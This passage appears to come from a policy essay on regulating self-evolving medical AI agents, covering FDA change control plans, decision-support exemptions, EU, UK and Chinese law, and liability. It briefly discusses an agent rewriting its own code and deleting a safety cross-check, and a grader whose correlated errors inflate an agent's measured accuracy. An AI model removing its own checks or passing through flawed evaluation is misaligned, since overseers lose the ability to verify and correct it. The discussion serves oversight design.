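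Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how often updates are good and how quickly staff can spot a bad one. Let $p$ be the share of updates that are good, $b$ the benefit per patient of a good update, and $h$ the harm per patient of a bad one. Testing takes $D$ days, and a bad update stays in use for $L$ days before someone withdraws it. If testing always distinguishes good updates from bad ones, immediate release does better on average only when:

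$$p\,b\,D > (1-p)\,h\,L$$

In an invented example, a good update prevents 2 missed clots per 1,000 patients, a bad one causes 3, and testing takes 180 days. If staff withdraw a bad update after 90 days, releasing updates immediately leads to fewer missed clots than testing them first when more than 43% of updates are good. If staff take a year, that threshold rises to 75%. The choice therefore depends on how quickly staff detect bad updates as well as on how many updates are good.

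A hospital could match the amount of testing to how easy a mistake would be to notice. A change to the layout of a report could go out after a short test, because clinicians would soon complain if it were confusing. A rule for when the agent should skip a scan or send a patient home can fail without anyone noticing, so it should go through every stage of testing. Urgent safety notices need a separate route, so that staff can block a withdrawn drug the same day without releasing anything else the agent has learned.

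## What medical device and AI law requires

A hospital can ask for every test described above, but a developer only has to run those that the law or a contract requires. Medical device law is mostly written for products that change after sale only when their makers decide to change them, and self-evolving agents don't fit that description. Regulators have responded mainly by letting companies get approval for some changes in advance.

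### Predetermined change control plans

In the United States, a company usually needs FDA authorisation before it sells moderate- or high-risk medical software. If it later makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it generally has to apply again. Under an exception Congress created in December 2022, a company can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application and, once FDA authorises the plan, make the listed changes without a new application.

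The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the National Law Review dates to 18 August 2025. According to Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, it keeps the same three parts as before. The edition it replaced, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), describes them in detail:

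1. The description of modifications lists each planned change, how often it will happen, whether software or a person will carry it out, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. It includes pass marks fixed in advance, and a change that fails them for good doesn't go out.
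3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change on its own, then of all the changes together.

The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. If a company departs from its plan, FDA would generally treat the device as adulterated and misbranded and can seek a seizure or an injunction.

The 2024 edition does not exclude self-evolving systems. FDA wrote that it would consider plans in which software makes the changes automatically, and suggested that companies set boundaries on these updates. But it recommended that plans contain a limited number of specific changes that the company can test. That is difficult for an agent whose main attraction is finding improvements nobody has thought of.

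### Three changes to a doctor agent

The FDA's examples are simpler devices, such as software that checks for misplaced feeding tubes, so the table below is an interpretation of how the three parts might apply to a doctor agent.

| Change | What the plan could list | What the protocol would test | What the impact assessment should consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new memory rule | Rules that add a question or a test for a named group of patients | The agent with and without the rule, including on patients it might harm | Rules that are safe alone but harmful together |
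| Retrained weights | Retraining on new records of the same kind | The new version against both the original and the latest version | Lost ability on rare diseases |
| Self-edited code | A faster version of one named step | Whether every safety check still runs | Removal of a check that rarely changes the result |

Retrained weights are the kind of change that best fits a plan FDA has authorized in advance. FDA gives the hypothetical example of a monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The manufacturer retrains it to give fewer false alarms and needs no new application, because the plan covers this change. In a second scenario, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, and the manufacturer would need a new application to advertise that ability. The same problem could easily arise with a doctor agent, since practice on one disease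 may teach it something about another.

A rule the agent stores in memory is harder to classify because the 2024 edition is written mainly around retraining. But a rule that changes who gets a scan could significantly affect safety, so it would not obviously be exempt just because the model's weights stay the same. A plan could allow the agent to store rules that add questions but bar rules that skip tests, such as "If young and anxious, reassure."

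Code that the agent edits itself is the hardest kind of change to fit into the plan. A company can't describe a specific change that its agent has yet to invent, and permission to rewrite any part of the code would make the rest of the plan meaningless. If the agent deletes a cross-check that the plan doesn't mention, the company has to notice the deletion and probably needs to submit a new application.

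### Whether FDA requires patient outcomes

The FDA expects a reference standard suited to the device, such as a scan, a laboratory result or a panel of clinicians, and doesn't require companies to check every update against patient outcomes. Of the six hypothetical devices in the 2024 edition, only the one that recommends ventilator settings has its update validated against patient outcomes and adverse events.

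FDA asks two questions in that edition that come close to the central problem of the closed loop: whether any part of the reference standard is automated, and whether the standard's errors are independent of the device's errors or positively correlated with them.

A hypothetical example shows why it matters whether the grader's errors are correlated with the agent's. Suppose 100 patients have a blood clot and the agent finds 75 of the clots. The developer doesn't know the true number and relies on an automatic grader, which identifies 80 of the clots and raises no false alarms. If the grader's errors are independent of the agent's, the agent will have found about 60 of those 80, so its measured sensitivity will be about 75%, which is correct. But if the agent also missed all 20 clots that the grader missed, it will have found 75 of the 80, and its measured sensitivity will be about 94%.

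FDA lists these as questions for companies to consider, so it doesn't forbid an automated standard. But a company can't switch from the standard in its plan without a new application. In another ventilator scenario, the manufacturer needs one because it can't use the reference standard it promised and substitutes a different one. A developer who promised to follow patients for 90 days would also need a new application to replace that follow-up with a language model's grades.

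The 2024 edition also includes a question about whether the company will rerun earlier patients' data through an updated model and tell those patients about any important change in their results. This could lead to a phone call and a scan for the woman whose clot looked like asthma. Few other safeguards would help a patient the agent has already sent home.

### Decision support that escapes device review

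Many doctor agents may never need a change plan. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) discuss the four criteria, all of which the software has to meet:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a CT scan or a heart tracing.
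- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's notes or a guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decisions or makes recommendations to one.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

A text-based agent that advises a doctor and shows its reasons could qualify, but not if it read the scan itself or advised patients directly. Zhu and colleagues divide medical agents into three levels of autonomy: assisted agents, which need a clinician to confirm every decision; cooperative agents, which plan and carry out tasks for a clinician to review; and fully autonomous agents, which involve a person only for exceptions. They report that no current system fully reaches the third level. An agent at that level would fail the fourth criterion because no professional would review most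 of its decisions.

None of the four criteria concerns whether the software changes itself. An exempt agent could therefore rewrite its memory every night without the FDA reviewing the changes, as long as it still met all four.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current interpretation. FDA revised it on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version on 29 January. Law firms commenting on the 6 January version described a looser approach than in 2022. Covington reports that FDA will not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The National Law Review notes that FDA doesn't explain how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate.

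If an agent has learned to attribute breathlessness in asthmatic patients to asthma and the error has become entrenched, it will present an inhaler as the only sensible option. A regulator would have to know that the patient might have a clot to see that they also needed a scan.

The National Law Review also found that FDA had removed most of its earlier language treating software for time-critical decisions as a device, but had left it in at least one place. It is therefore unclear whether an agent that assesses possible clots counts as a device. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports that FDA also dropped its discussion of automation bias. The evidence makes that change hard to defend. The exemption depends on doctors catching the software's mistakes, but in the Pakistani trial described earlier, physicians with AI training reasoned worse when ChatGPT's suggestions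 contained errors.

FDA's commissioner said the January revisions would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the revised guidance doesn't specifically mention AI and that FDA issued it without asking for public comment.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act deals with continued learning more directly. It classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that a notified body must certify. A notified body is an organisation that a national authority designates to assess devices. Most diagnostic software meets this test because the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) generally places software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, and those classes require certification.

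Three provisions of the AI Act matter most for a self-evolving agent.

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and must address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. The provision applies to an agent that records missed clots as asthma and later learns from those records. But it doesn't require developers to use patient outcomes to address the problem, and a developer might argue that automatic consistency checks are enough. The provision also doesn't apply to an agent that learns only from simulated patients and stops learning before release, although the Act's general accuracy requirement still does.

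Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it. This protects patients from individual mistakes, but it barely addresses who should approve what the system learns. A doctor can reject one recommendation without knowing that a new memory rule produced it and will produce it again.

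Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. It exempts changes to systems that keep learning if the provider determined the changes in advance and documented them at the first assessment. The exemption resembles FDA's change plans, but the article doesn't specify how precisely the provider must describe the changes. A description such as "The agent will store useful rules" should not qualify, because the exemption requires changes in both the system and its performance to be predetermined, and the provider can't predict how rules that don't yet exist will affect performance.

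The MDR has no exception for planned changes as explicit as the AI Act's. Depending on the certification route, a manufacturer may need the notified body's approval for a change that could affect a certified device's safety or performance, even if the change counts as planned under the AI Act.

The MDR comes closer than the AI Act to requiring verified outcomes, because manufacturers must evaluate clinical evidence and keep collecting it after release. The regulation defines clinical benefit by outcomes that matter to patients, but these include outcomes related to diagnosis. A manufacturer may therefore be able to show benefit by proving that its software diagnoses accurately, without showing that patients live longer or feel better.

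Most of the AI Act's duties for medical devices do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in the National Law Review, reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the deadline for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where Articles 14, 15 and 43 would not apply to them directly. Until the August 2028 deadline, the MDR remains the main protection.

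### Great Britain and China

Great Britain regulates medical software under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which predate modern AI. They place much software in the lowest risk class, where the manufacturer can declare for itself that the product complies. In 2023, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, FDA and Health Canada published principles for predetermined change control plans. The regulators recommended that plans be bounded, based on risk and evidence, and transparent to users, but the principles are not law. Stricter duties to monitor devices after release took effect in June 2025. These duties should reveal some harm, but they don't require a company to verify the outcome behind each thing an agent learns.

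Device rules may also not cover general chatbots whose makers don't sell them for medical use. Rosenthal and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 doctors in the United Kingdom in which 20% reported using generative AI in their practice, presumably with tools that no regulator had approved for that use.

China limits autonomy more firmly. Its 2022 rules on online medical care forbid AI software from replacing doctors in providing care and ban automatically generated prescriptions. An agent that prescribed on its own in an online clinic would break these rules even if its prescriptions were accurate.

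China's medical device regulator generally puts AI software that recommends diagnoses or treatments in the highest risk class if the algorithm isn't yet well established. Its technical guidelines treat a new algorithm as a major update that needs fresh approval. Retraining on new data also counts as major if the change in performance from the approved version is statistically significant. This rule is clear, but a small test set can easily miss a real decline. Like the American and European rules, it doesn't require every update to be judged by patient outcomes.

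### What Utah's staged approach leaves open

Unlike China, Utah has allowed a chatbot to renew prescriptions. The state can agree to relax some of its own rules while a company tests an AI product. In the Doctronic pilot described earlier, physicians' checks loosen in stages.

This staged approach is more cautious than granting full autonomy at once, but the early stages end after a set number of patients rather than after verified outcomes. The chatbot could therefore gain more autonomy without anyone finding out whether a renewed drug had caused harm. A state agreement also can't waive federal device law.

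### Who answers for harm after a self-made change

Suppose a hospital buys an agent in January. In March the agent learns the false asthma rule from the hospital's patients, and in April a doctor follows its recommendation to send home a woman with a clot. The company says the version it sold had no such rule, the hospital says nobody there wrote it, and the doctor says the recommendation looked reasonable.

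The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. When a court decides whether a product was defective, it must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after release. The directive's introduction adds that a manufacturer who designs a product to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A company that still controlled a medical AI agent's updates would therefore have a weak defence.

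The woman would still have to show that the agent was defective and that the defect harmed her. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can presume a defect when technical complexity makes one too difficult to prove. This gives companies a strong reason to keep a record of every version of the agent.

Under the AI Act, a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. If the agent modifies itself by learning from the hospital's patients, it isn't obvious that the hospital has modified it.

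In the United States, liability for harm to a patient depends mostly on state law. A patient might sue the company over a defective product, or the doctor and hospital for negligence. The Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that federal law bars many state claims over devices that passed FDA's strictest review, premarket approval. Devices that FDA cleared as similar to existing ones generally lack this protection. Courts have mostly not addressed how to treat a change that an approved agent made to itself.

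British law also allows claims for negligence and defective products, but the Consumer Protection Act 1987 doesn't clearly treat standalone software as a product. China's Civil Code makes it easier to find someone to sue, because a patient harmed by a defective medical device can claim compensation from either the manufacturer or the hospital. A hospital that pays can recover the money from the manufacturer if the manufacturer was at fault.

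### Tools that hospitals build themselves

An agent that a hospital builds for its own patients may avoid much of this oversight.

| Place | Position of a hospital-built agent | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Unclear. FDA's registration rules exempt practitioners who make devices solely for their own practice, but a hospital's software may not qualify | Updates that FDA may never see |
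| European Union | The MDR exempts it from certification if the hospital meets basic safety requirements, keeps records, reviews its use and shows that no equivalent product meets its patients' needs | Independent review of changes. The AI Act's high-risk duties may not apply either, because no notified body has to assess it |
| Great Britain | The 2002 regulations generally don't apply if the hospital doesn't supply it to anyone else | Most device-law duties, though negligence law still applies |

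The exemptions make sense for a simple program that fills a local need, but less sense for an agent that builds its own memory. This is because a hospital is unlikely to have as many testers as a large manufacturer, and people outside the hospital may never learn of mistakes.

### Flexible rules or a new approval after each change

Flexible rules let patients benefit sooner from real improvements. FDA aims to decide on its most common type of device application within 90 days of review time, and an agent that learns every night would produce 90 new versions in that time. Rosenthal and colleagues describe FDA's change plans as an important step towards systems that learn in use. They also cite a study of 521 AI devices that FDA had authorised, more than 40% of which lacked clinical validation data. Approval before sale evidently doesn't guarantee good evidence, and continuous monitoring by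 hospitals might produce more of it.

That statistic also supports stricter approval. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that patient outcomes may be the hardest data to collect, so a flexible system could rely instead on faster signals that reveal little about patients' health, such as how long doctors spend on their notes.

Requiring a new approval after each change means that someone who doesn't profit from the update reviews it. It also creates a public record and makes it easier to establish which version harmed a patient. But it delays updates and produces many applications, which could distract reviewers from the riskiest ones. And if every application relies on scores from the agent's own grader, reviewers could approve the same entrenched error in each of 90 reviews.

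A reasonable compromise would base the approval requirement on what a change allows the agent to do. Advance plans suit retraining within fixed limits. A change that lets the agent skip tests, treat a new group of patients or act without confirmation should need new approval, even if it alters only one line of the agent's memory. In both cases, regulators should require a reference standard from outside the agent's learning loop. The FDA already asks companies whether their reference standard shares the device's errors, and it could refuse to authorise automatic updates when a company can't show that its standard does not share them.
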